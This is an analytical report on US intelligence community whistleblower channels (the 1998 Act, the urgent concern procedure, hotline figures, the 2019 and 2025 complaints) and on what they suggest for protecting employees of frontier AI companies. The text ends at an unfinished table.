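# Intelligence community whistleblower channels as a model for protecting AI company employees

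## What a whistleblower channel does, and why secrecy makes it harder

A whistleblower channel lets someone inside an organisation report wrongdoing or danger to a person with the power to act on it, under rules that forbid the organisation from punishing them for the report. Employees of the US intelligence agencies have had their own channel to Congress since the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They may use it to report only to officials whom the government trusts with secrets, not to the press or the public. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the systems they were building, and SB 53, a California law of 2025, grants part of what they asked for. AI company employees also work with information that their employers keep secret, so the intelligence channels are a natural model to examine.

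### Whistleblowing, leaking and dissent

In a standard scholarly definition from 1985, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli described whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people who may be able to do something about them. *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, by the philosophers Kumar and Santoro, adds that the whistleblower aims to reveal misconduct, or a breach of democratic procedure, that endangers or could endanger the public interest. Neither definition requires the disclosure to be lawful.

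The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director (the DNI) heads the US intelligence community, defines whistleblowing as the lawful disclosure, to an "authorized recipient", of information that the discloser reasonably believes to be evidence of wrongdoing. Wrongdoing here covers breaches of laws and regulations, officials' abuse of their authority, gross mismanagement or waste of money, and any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Including danger matters for AI because a danger can be substantial and specific even when nobody is breaking a law. A report that meets this definition is a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it.

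ODNI does not count personal grievances, policy disputes or management disagreements as whistleblowing. An analyst who missed a promotion has a grievance, and one who thinks the agency should spend more on satellites and less on informants has a policy view. An analyst who discovers that the agency paid for a satellite that was never built has something to disclose. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) adds that a difference of opinion over policy or strategy can still be protected if it rests on a reasonable concern about legality or constitutionality. Concerns about danger are harder to separate from policy disputes, because whether a risk is worth taking is partly a policy question.

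US law does not define leaking. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) uses the word in its everyday sense, for an insider's deliberate disclosure of protected government information to the media or the public. By ODNI's test a leaker is not a whistleblower, whatever the motive, because a reporter is not an authorised recipient. The American Constitution Society (2018) rejects that usage. It applied the word "whistleblower" to Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) who gave a news site a classified report on Russian cyberattacks aimed at the 2016 election, and objected that officials say "leaker" to make legitimate disclosures sound criminal. Whichever word is used, the choice of recipient makes a large legal difference. Giving a secret document to an inspector general is a cleared disclosure,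 meaning that the recipient has official authority to receive it, while giving it to a journalist may be a crime.

### Classified information and the people who may hear it

Information becomes classified when an authorised official judges that its release could damage national security. President Barack Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets three levels: Confidential where a release could cause damage, Secret where the damage could be serious, and Top Secret where it could be "exceptionally grave". A person who wants access needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Two colleagues with the same clearance may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other.

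The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. An employee who suspects that an official has done so may challenge the classification inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments. The order does not authorize the employee to publish the information instead.

Within the executive branch, serious complaints usually go to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, which receives complaints, conducts audits and investigates. The intelligence community has 18 members, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024). In addition to the inspectors general of individual agencies, the community has an Inspector General of the Intelligence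 Community (ICIG), whose remit covers the programmes under the DNI.

In Congress, the reports go to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. By statute, the President must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) traces Congress's interest in such reports to the 1970s, when the media exposed abuses from an earlier period of weak congressional oversight.

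The executive branch discloses some intelligence programmes to only a few members of Congress. Covert actions are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of one to eight members, known as the Gang of Eight: the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. By custom, with no basis in statute, the executive branch briefs only the four committee leaders on some other sensitive programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* gives the example of warrantless surveillance, which the Bush administration first disclosed to those four alone. It also reports the complaint that both arrangements keep members from consulting colleagues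 and staff. A whistleblower from such a programme who approaches another committee member may therefore be describing something that member has never heard of.

### What a frontier developer's staff can see

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. SB 53 identifies these developers by the computing power they use, which an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly describes as "an extraordinarily high amount".

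AI companies know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily discover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions training data, safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal evaluations, much of which companies do not publish. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly use highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, including generating training data, evaluating models and working on safety. When a model is public, users run into its faults and companies often respond with improvements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that purely internal use produces no such signal, which helps explain why governments and the public see so little of it. If an internal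 model behaves dangerously, the first person to notice will very probably be an employee.

The lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create a model have the expertise to identify its risks. They imagine a company that learns from a routine safety test that its new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get round, and it gives the public an inaccurate account of the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. Under the law at the time they wrote, an employee who was fired after confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might therefore have had no recourse.

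### Two kinds of secrecy

The state protects its secrets with criminal law. Prosecutors rely mainly on the Espionage Act, which dates from the First World War and covers information relating to the national defence, whether or not it is classified. Some prosecutions of alleged whistleblowers have failed, but Mulligan and Elsea report that no defendant has been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure.

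A company protects its secrets with contracts and trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Deliberate theft of trade secrets can be a federal crime, but the usual penalties for breaking a confidentiality agreement are dismissal and a lawsuit. Some companies have also used non-disparagement agreements, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, even by citing public facts. Classification can also cover public facts, because under the executive order a leak does not automatically declassify the information.

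The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, whereas trade secret law exists to protect a competitive advantage. On its face, that gives a company a weaker case than an intelligence agency for keeping a public danger secret. But a company still has some claim to secrecy. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a whistleblower law could let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor.

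In other respects the AI employee is worse placed than the intelligence officer. The rules on classified information specify who may lawfully hear a concern, whereas a confidentiality agreement need not name anyone outside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that employees may fear breaching their contracts even when they talk to external reviewers of the company's own safety commitments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, found that existing whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. Yet corporate secrecy is also a reason to want whistleblowers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the most important reason to pay attention to them is that intellectual property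 law often hides crucial information about AI systems.

The two kinds of secrecy have begun to overlap. In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". An AI company employee who learned of a danger from a classified assessment could be bound to secrecy by both a contract with the employer and criminal law.

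### Six questions to ask of a channel

Suppose a company makes chilled meals for hospitals. A refrigeration technician sees in the temperature logs that one cold store warms up for several hours on most nights, long enough for bacteria to multiply. In this example, the law limits only the temperature of the meals on delivery, and the meals meet that limit. The technician has signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the logs. Whether the technician can safely warn someone who will act depends on the answers to six questions.

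1. What may the technician report? A channel that accepts only violations of law has no use for the logs. A channel that accepts substantial and specific dangers does.
2. Who may report? The technician may work for an outside firm that services the refrigerators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the coverage of contractors and other third parties a central question for AI.
3. To whom may the report go? The plant manager, a public food inspector and a newspaper could each do something different with it. ODNI's rule is that the recipient should be able to correct the wrongdoing.
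4. Who can block it? If every report must pass through the plant manager, whose bonus depends on output, the manager is a gatekeeper: an official who can delay, narrow or stop a disclosure before it reaches its recipient.
5. Does the channel protect the technician's identity? If only two people read the logs, leaving a name off the report hides very little. In the intelligence agencies an inspector general may not name a complainant without consent unless disclosure becomes unavoidable in the investigation. That rule binds the inspector general and nobody else, the Congressional Research Service notes, so it does not restrain a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name.
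6. What remedy follows reprisal, meaning punishment for the disclosure? A court that can order the company to take the technician back offers more than an office that can only recommend it. The watchdog group POGO, in POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, criticises the intelligence system on this point, because inspectors general cannot force an agency that retaliates to put matters right.

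Some evidence suggests that these features matter. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concluded that programmes are likely to work better when they protect whistleblowers and let them report anonymously, and also when they pay rewards, advise people who are still deciding whether to report, and have enough staff and money. Because the sample consists of people who did blow the whistle, it cannot show how many others kept quiet or what would have persuaded them to speak.

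Even if a channel did well on all six questions, the cold store might still go unrepaired. A food inspector can order repairs, and a company that ignores the order risks bad publicity. The intelligence committees have much more difficulty using publicity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) explains that a committee may vote to release a secret in the public interest. If the executive branch wants the secret kept, however, the committee must notify the President before releasing it, and an objection from the President can send the matter to the full chamber. By early 2023 the House appeared to have used its procedure once, in 2018, when President Donald Trump agreed to declassify the document and the full House never had to vote.

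Secrecy and correction also depend on each other. The Congressional Research Service reasons that employees who trust an official channel are more likely to stay within it, while those who don't may keep silent or take classified information elsewhere. This reasoning is about anonymity and fear of reprisal, but it plausibly applies to results too, since employees have little reason to trust a channel that never gets anything fixed. Intelligence agencies and AI companies both face the question of whether a channel that keeps information secret can also get a danger corrected.

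## The urgent concern procedure: how a complaint is meant to reach Congress

Intelligence employees who want to report a serious problem to Congress can use the urgent concern procedure, which dates from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who judges whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or to the Director of National Intelligence, who must forward it to the intelligence committees.

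### Why Congress passed the 1998 Act

Before the Act, employees with classified evidence of wrongdoing could ask their managers for permission to tell Congress, or approach an intelligence committee without permission. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence reported in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998) that few employees were willing to do either, and that some feared reprisal either way. Its members and staff had informally questioned junior and mid-level officers and agency psychologists. They heard that employees would not come forward without a recognised channel inside their own agency that protected the secrets involved and protected employees from both official punishment and hostile colleagues. These inquiries help explain why the Act sends complaints through inspectors general.

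A legal dispute gave Congress another reason to act. According to the committee, agency managers might discourage employees from approaching it directly but had not, as far as it knew, punished those who did. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, undermined this arrangement in a November 1996 memorandum. The office argued that the President, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, has ultimate authority over national security information, so Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to pass such information to one of its members without authorisation.

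The Senate responded with a provision directing the President to tell employees that no law prohibited them from disclosing classified evidence of wrongdoing to the appropriate committee. President Bill Clinton threatened a veto, and in 1997 Congress settled for a non-binding statement. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version of the provision 93 to 1, and the administration threatened another veto.

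At hearings in the House that May, Randolph Moss of the Justice Department argued that whoever decides to disclose a secret must act on the President's authority and answer to the President. Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, replied that the Constitution divides responsibility for national security between the President and Congress, and that Congress kept the power to obtain the information it needs for its work. The committee agreed with Fisher and found no constitutional basis for requiring the President's approval.

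The committee had more sympathy for the administration's practical objections. The CIA's general counsel pointed out that a whistleblower might describe a covert action to committee members whom the President had chosen not to inform. A careless disclosure about a suspected spy might alert the suspect. A State Department lawyer said a leak could have been disastrous for Henry Kissinger's secret negotiations with China, which led to President Richard Nixon's visit.

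The committee's chairman, Porter Goss, had tried to meet such objections in the original bill with a "holdback" clause, which recognised that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department considered that version constitutional. Goss then removed the clause because he concluded that it was unwarranted and could weaken Congress's position. Agency heads were to discuss any worries about very sensitive disclosures with the committee instead.

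Complaints still had to pass through the agency head, however. The committee took this route from the Inspector General Act of 1978, under which inspectors general report especially serious problems to the agency head, who passes the reports to Congress. The Senate committee that shaped the 1978 law accepted that an agency head might, in rare cases, delete material that the law forbade Congress to see, but it expected the agency head to tell Congress about the deletion. The 1998 Act similarly left the constitutional question open. It gives nobody the power to withhold a credible complaint, but it did not make the President give up the claim to have that power.

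Goss's original bill would also have made the procedure the only route to Congress. After witnesses objected, the committee made it an additional one. The CIA's nondisclosure agreement at the time already allowed employees to report activities they considered unlawful or improper directly to either committee, as long as they followed the rules for handling secrets.

### From complaint to committee

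The 1998 Act added the procedure to two statutes, one for the CIA's inspector general and one for the inspectors general who cover the other intelligence agencies. When Congress created the ICIG in 2010, it added a third version, now section 3033(k)(5) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*). Employees of any intelligence agency, people on loan to an agency, and employees of its contractors may use it. Former employees may use it for matters that arose while they worked there.

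Suppose an analyst submits a complaint on 1 March and confirms three days later that they intend to report it to Congress. If the ICIG and the DNI each take all the time the law allows, the complaint reaches the committees on 24 March.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The analyst submits the complaint to the ICIG | It must be in writing, but the ICIG must write down a spoken complaint if the analyst cannot do so |
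| 4 March | The analyst confirms the intention to report to Congress | The 14 calendar days begin, with this day as the first |
| 17 March | The ICIG finds that the complaint appears credible and sends it to the DNI | Last day for the ICIG's decision |
| 20 March | The ICIG tells the analyst about the decision | Three days after any action on the complaint |
| 24 March | The DNI forwards the complaint to both intelligence committees, with any comments | Seven calendar days after receiving it |

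Until December 2024, the 14 days began when the inspector general received the complaint, according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. Under the current rule, an employee who describes a serious problem without mentioning Congress does not start the 14-day period.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) has to decide only whether the complaint appears credible, which is much easier than establishing that it is true. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wanted inspectors general to have only limited power to judge credibility, although its version of the bill allowed them 60 days. The ICIG has 14 days, which is not long to obtain classified records from another agency. In its *Semiannual Report* (2026), the ICIG complains of "substantive delays" in getting information. It has no technical access of its own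 to most records outside ODNI, so it must often request them from offices that the subjects of a complaint may work closely with or even lead.

While the ICIG and the DNI consider the complaint, the analyst may tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that it exists and when it was submitted. This permission does not cover its contents, but a committee that knows the submission date can work out when the complaint is due and ask where it is.

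If the ICIG does not find the complaint credible, or sends the DNI an inaccurate version, the analyst may contact one or both committees directly. The House committee intended the employee alone to judge whether the version was accurate. The statute sets two conditions for direct contact:

1. The analyst must first give the DNI, through the ICIG, a statement of the complaint and notice that they intend to contact the committees.
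2. The analyst must obtain security direction from the DNI, again through the ICIG, and follow it. Security direction is the instruction on how to contact the committees without exposing secrets. It might specify a secure room, for example, or the staff members who hold the right clearances.

The House committee expected employees to be able to meet both conditions anonymously, so that the agency head would know about the complaint but not who had made it. The statute sets no deadline for the security direction, which is most awkward when the complaint is about the DNI. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported on one such complaint, made in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, who was then the DNI.

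### What counts as an urgent concern

The U.S. Code recognises three kinds of urgent concern:

- A "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. The problem must affect national security, and a mere disagreement about public policy does not count.
- A false statement to Congress about a material fact relating to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, or the wilful withholding of such a fact from Congress.
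- Reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern under the procedure.

Congress broadened this definition in the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal 2023 by dropping two requirements. The Congressional Research Service notes that an urgent concern previously had to involve classified information, and that a complaint to the ICIG had to fall within the DNI's responsibility.

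As the statute is worded, the exclusion of policy disagreements applies only to serious problems and abuses, and not to false statements, which makes it harder to apply than it looks. An analyst who thinks that a surveillance programme costs far more than its results justify has a difference of opinion about policy. But if the agency has told the intelligence committees that the programme stopped four attacks, and the analyst has seen files showing that it stopped none, the analyst can report the claim as a false statement to Congress, even if the motive is still a dislike of the programme.

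A danger that breaks no law is harder to classify as an urgent concern. Suppose a contractor finds that the software an agency uses to identify people in drone footage often picks the wrong person, and no law or order sets a minimum accuracy. The contractor has a good argument that this is an urgent concern, because a "problem" or "deficiency" need not be illegal. But the managers may reply that they know the error rate and accept it because a more cautious system would miss real threats. The complaint then looks like a policy disagreement, and the statute has no test for distinguishing that from a deficiency. The contractor would have a much stronger case if the managers did not know the error rate or had concealed it. Under a similar definition, AI company employees would face the same difficulty in reporting lawful but dangerous decisions.

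An allegation of serious abuse can also fail to qualify as an urgent concern. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), one recent complainant alleged that an employee had directed a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans, in violation of the executive order that governs intelligence activities. The ICIG decided that this was not an urgent concern because the complainant and witnesses agreed that no collection had taken place, and because the supposed instruction might have been part of a discussion rather than an order. The ICIG also relied on witnesses who contradicted the complainant and on the absence of supporting records. Those last two reasons concern whether the complaint was true, which is a separate question of credibility and has little to do with the definition of an urgent concern.

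The statute expressly lets employees go directly to the committees when the ICIG finds a complaint not credible, but it is less clear about complaints that the ICIG considers outside the definition of an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service reads the Act as letting employees take these to the committees too. It also cites a 2019 letter from Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, who wrote that the DNI had allowed such complaints to go to the committees in past cases. In the flowchart that the ICIG published in 2026, however, the procedure ends once a complaint is found to fall outside the definition. The ICIG may still look into the matter under other powers, but the chart shows no further route to Congress for the employee.

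Since March 2022, the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal 2022 has given the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. In 2019, the Justice Department had contradicted the ICIG, arguing that the term did not cover wrongdoing outside any intelligence activity or outside the intelligence community. Under the current law, the department may still hold that opinion but cannot impose it on the inspector general. But the inspector general's judgement now matters more, because nobody else in the executive branch can correct an inspector general who reads the definition too narrowly.

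### What the Act leaves out

The Congressional Research Service describes the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act as a process for making complaints securely. Despite its name, the act contains no specific protection against reprisal. Congress and President Obama added protections later, beginning with general provisions in 2010.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence listed reprisal as an urgent concern to give agency heads a duty, which they could not delegate, to tell Congress when an employee reported it. The committee added that it would not tolerate reprisals. An employee who is fired for making a complaint can therefore make another complaint about the firing, but the Act does not provide for reinstatement or compensation.

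The statute bars courts from reviewing anything the DNI or the inspector general does under the procedure, so an employee cannot ask a judge to intervene if the inspector general rejects a sound complaint or the DNI keeps one for longer than seven days. Enforcement depends on the intelligence committees, which can question the officials responsible if they learn that a complaint exists. The procedure does not require the committees to investigate a complaint they receive or to tell the employee what they did about it.

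### Hotlines

Most people who report a problem to the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) use its hotline rather than the urgent concern procedure. The hotline accepts reports by telephone, fax, post, email, web form or drop box, and in person. The ICIG has separate forms for hotline and urgent concern complaints.

The hotline is open to the public and covers activities within the DNI's responsibility. Callers may report broadly the same kinds of wrongdoing that ODNI's definition of whistleblowing covers, including a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety, which the definition of urgent concern does not mention. A hotline complaint therefore doesn't have to meet that definition, but nobody has to decide on it within 14 days or forward it to Congress.

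At intake, the ICIG's analysts explain the caller's options and legal protections. They then clarify the allegation and look for witnesses and supporting evidence. The inspector general can send the matter to ODNI's managers or another agency, or approve a preliminary review, a quick test of the allegation in a few targeted steps. If the review justifies more work, a formal investigation may follow.

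Referral is common because 12 inspectors general share responsibility for the 18 members of the intelligence community. When two of them could take a case, the law requires them to agree quickly on which one will. The Intelligence Community Inspector General reports that this process has often worked badly because of a lack of staff, shared information and binding rules. The office has asked Congress for the power to set deadlines and choose a lead office.

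Callers who remain anonymous have the most protection, but investigators then have difficulty asking them questions or reporting back. Callers can instead give their name and ask for confidentiality, in which case the ICIG must protect the name. The U.S. Code lets the ICIG disclose an employee's name only when disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation or to a Justice Department official who is deciding whether to prosecute. The public cannot obtain the name through a freedom of information request.

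Since December 2024, telling the ICIG about classified information that an employee had no authority to see has counted as an authorised disclosure, as long as the employee follows the security procedures. This overrides any nondisclosure agreement, but it does not allow the employee to take classified documents home or store them insecurely.

### What the figures show

The ICIG logged 663 hotline contacts in fiscal 2019 and 2,432 in fiscal 2024, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). A contact can be a general question or a referral from another office. A complaint is a contact that contains a specific allegation or raises a possible concern within the ICIG's remit. The 2026 report separates the two:

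| Period | All contacts | Complaints among them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | 867 | 116 |
| April to September 2023 | 1,098 | 165 |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 1,352 | 149 |
| April to September 2024 | 1,080 | 144 |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 892 | 169 |
| April to September 2025 | 1,145 | 247 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 1,177 | 318 |

Complaints nearly doubled between the winter of 2024–25 and the following winter, while total contacts rose by about a third. Wrongdoing may have increased, or employees may have become more willing to report it. The ICIG also reorganised its intake office during the latest period, so staff may have sorted contacts differently.

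Of the 318 complaints, 111 came from ODNI and 101 from members of the public. Only 14 came from the CIA and 17 from the NSA, probably because both agencies have their own inspectors general. Eleven complaints were anonymous. The ICIG's remit covers about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel, so only a very small share of them contact its hotline.

Urgent concern complaints are rare. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) counted three between October 2024 and March 2025, and seven in the same period a year later. None of the seven had reached the Director of National Intelligence or Congress through the procedure by the end of March 2026. The ICIG decided that three were not urgent concerns and that the complainants in two others were not eligible to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew their intent to report to Congress, and one case remained open.

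One of the three complaints that did not meet the definition concerned the handling of an equal opportunity complaint, which the ICIG considered an individual employment grievance. Another alleged that employees had abused their authority. The ICIG found that this allegation rested mainly on speculation about the employees' motives. It received more evidence after the 14 days had passed, however, and left open the possibility of further work. Without access to the classified details, an outsider cannot tell whether the ICIG was right to stop all three or applied the definition too strictly.

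None of these counts shows how often a report got a problem corrected. The ICIG referred 134 complaints to other bodies in the latest period, but its public report does not give their outcomes. The ICIG had closed 43 per cent of the period's new hotline complaints by the end of March, but an office can close a complaint because it fixed the problem, found no evidence or had no jurisdiction. Of the 11 investigations it completed, two confirmed the allegations and one partly confirmed them. Those three led to recommendations to ODNI's chief operating officer, who would have to act on them before anything changed.

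The law requires the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) to state in each semiannual report whether agencies have completed the corrective action recommended in earlier reports. In 2026 the ICIG wrote that it had no status updates on significant earlier recommendations. Even less information is available about other agencies. A 2019 law required the ICIG to set up a system for learning about relevant whistleblower complaints made to the other inspectors general. By 2026 only a few of them were taking part, and staff were compiling their reports by hand.

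Some evidence suggests that hotline reports lead to corrections. Before the President's State of the Union address in February 2026, information from the hotline prompted the ICIG to inspect the ODNI office that plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. The inspectors made nine recommendations, and ODNI carried out several improvements before the speech.

Even an unsuccessful urgent concern complaint can have an effect. A former employee alleged that an officer had wrongly refused a request to convene a panel to review a reprisal case. The ICIG ruled that the complainant was not eligible to use the procedure, but it reviewed how it handled such requests and moved the work to its lawyers. The complaint appears in the published totals only as one of the two ineligible ones.

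## Officials who can hold back a complaint

An urgent concern complaint goes through the inspector general and the DNI, and either may have reasons to stop it. Even an employee who may contact the intelligence committees directly needs direction from the DNI on how to do so securely. The arrangement is least reliable when a complaint is about one of these officials, or about someone who can dismiss that official. The President, for example, can dismiss both the DNI and the ICIG.

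A gatekeeper with a conflict of interest can do harm without acting dishonestly. Officials who believe a complaint about them is baseless may easily find grounds for another legal review. Outsiders have trouble telling caution from obstruction, because the details are secret and courts cannot examine the decision. In 2019 a complaint about President Donald Trump stalled because the acting DNI did not forward it. In 2025 a complaint about the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, stalled because the complainant could not get security direction from her office.

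### The 2019 complaint about the President

In a phone call on 25 July 2019, Trump urged Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky to look into the business dealings of Hunter Biden and the conduct of Joe Biden, then a candidate to run against Trump in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). In August an intelligence employee complained to Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, that Trump was seeking foreign interference in the election. The complainant had not heard the call and relied on accounts from several officials.

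Atkinson decided that the complaint appeared credible and was an urgent concern. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, who had seven days to forward it. Maguire's office consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advised on 3 September that he did not have to forward it.

According to the summary in ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), the office reasoned that the alleged conduct did not relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. On this view, a President's conversation with a foreign leader is diplomacy, even if the President says something improper. Atkinson replied that the DNI's responsibilities include protecting elections from foreign interference. He also thought that a President who asked a foreign government for political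 help could become vulnerable to pressure from it.

The Justice Department had a reasonable argument from the wording of the law, which then required a complaint to the ICIG to fall within the DNI's responsibility. But the subject of the complaint headed the executive branch, which includes the department. The department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern and so did not have to be forwarded. This advice also spared the administration from claiming a power to withhold credible complaints, which the 1998 Act had neither granted nor ruled out.

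On 9 September Atkinson told the House intelligence committee in a letter that the complaint existed, but did not describe its contents. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena, and the dispute became public. On 25 September the White House published its record of the call, and the administration let the intelligence committees read the complaint, about three weeks after Maguire's deadline. The House impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, as PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* recounts. The complaint reached Congress because an inspector general was willing to alert the committee and because it concerned the President, which guaranteed public attention. An employee with a complaint about an obscure surveillance programme could not count on the same pressure.

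Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020 and told reporters that Atkinson had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Atkinson had spent 15 years at the Justice Department, and his reputation had persuaded some sceptical lawmakers to take the complaint seriously, according to Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*. ODNI reports that he contacted the inspectors general of the State, Justice and Defense departments to find out whether they could continue if someone stopped him. Gabbard cites this as evidence of overreach, but it also suggests that Atkinson did not expect his office's independence to protect the complaint.

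Congress's later amendments removed the legal basis for the Justice Department's argument, but the law still provides no remedy when a DNI withholds a credible complaint. Employees may go directly to the committees only if the inspector general has rejected the complaint or passed on an inaccurate version, and Atkinson had done neither. Under the statute, an employee whose complaint appears credible therefore has a weaker claim to go directly to Congress than one whose complaint does not.

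### The document release and the criminal referral

The 2019 complaint resurfaced in 2026, during Trump's second term. On 24 March the House intelligence committee, now led by the Republican Rick Crawford, voted to release transcripts of Atkinson's closed-door testimony. On 13 April Gabbard published documents from Atkinson's review, including notes of interviews with the complainant, and accused officials of conspiring to manufacture grounds for impeachment.

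Her main accusation was that Atkinson had relied on second-hand evidence. According to ODNI, he interviewed four people: the complainant, a friend of theirs who also worked in intelligence, and two character references who had no first-hand knowledge of the call. The friend told investigators they had to "read between the lines" of the conversation and that the suggestion of a trade became clear only in hindsight. Atkinson knew a record of the call existed but never asked for it.

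Atkinson had only to judge whether the complaint appeared credible, so some of this criticism is mistaken. Gabbard quotes his testimony that he had not investigated whether all the alleged actions took place, but the law did not require him to do so at that stage. Her office also points out that the ICIG changed its complaint form within months of the call to stop requiring first-hand knowledge. The statute does not require such knowledge, and a form cannot add that condition, so the old form was misleading.

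A better objection is that Atkinson did not have the call record, which was the best available evidence. He had told Maguire in August 2019 that he expected lengthy negotiations over access and did not need the record to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. The White House later published the record, so members of Congress could compare the complaint with what Trump had said. They disagreed about what his words meant and whether the words justified impeachment.

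Gabbard also charged that the complainant had hidden a contact with Congress. Before filing, the complainant had alerted Democratic staff of the House intelligence committee, but did not mention this when Atkinson's investigators asked who else knew. In October 2019, after press reports about the contact, the complainant called the ICIG and acknowledged it. The omission counts against the complainant's candour and kept relevant information about motive from Atkinson while he was judging credibility. He did know of some signs of political bias, including support for a rival candidate, according to the Washington Examiner. The complainant's motive mattered less once the call record was published, because the central claim no longer rested on one person's word.

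On 15 April ODNI sent the Justice Department a criminal referral, a request to consider an investigation or prosecution. A spokesperson said it concerned "one or more former employees" and their role in the impeachment. Fox News reported that it was aimed at Atkinson and the complainant. Cohen and colleagues report that when Gabbard was asked on television which laws they might have broken, she left the question to the department's lawyers.

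Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the referral an apparent "retaliatory act for whistleblowing itself" (*Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, 2026). He added that Gabbard had promised Congress under oath to guard against such reprisals. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, predicted that the referral would come to nothing but would discourage future whistleblowers.

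A referral is not always a reprisal, because a protected disclosure does not entitle anyone to lie to investigators. Gabbard's case would have been easier to assess if she had named a false statement and asked prosecutors to examine it. But she did not specify an offence, and her office also attacked Atkinson for sending the complaint to Congress, which he believed the law required. These facts support Warner's interpretation, although the text of the referral might support a different one.

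The release also weakened the complainant's anonymity. ODNI withheld the name but disclosed that the complainant was a former CIA employee and a registered Democrat who had worked closely with Biden and travelled with him to Ukraine. The statutory rule against naming a complainant binds the inspector general, and the DNI can declassify and publish much of what an inspector general has collected. An employee who speaks to investigators in confidence therefore has to consider that a future DNI might publish the notes.

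### The 2025 complaint about the DNI

When Gabbard made the referral, she was the subject of an urgent concern complaint. The complainant alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes". The complainant also alleged that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, again for political purposes. The Associated Press identified this as the legal office of Gabbard's own organisation, but the ICIG's letter to Congress referred only to "the responsible IC element". Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

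The complainant's lawyers set out the history of the case in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), quoting letters from the ICIG and the DNI's office. One of them, Andrew Bakaj, had also represented the 2019 complainant. The main events were as follows:

| Date | What happened |
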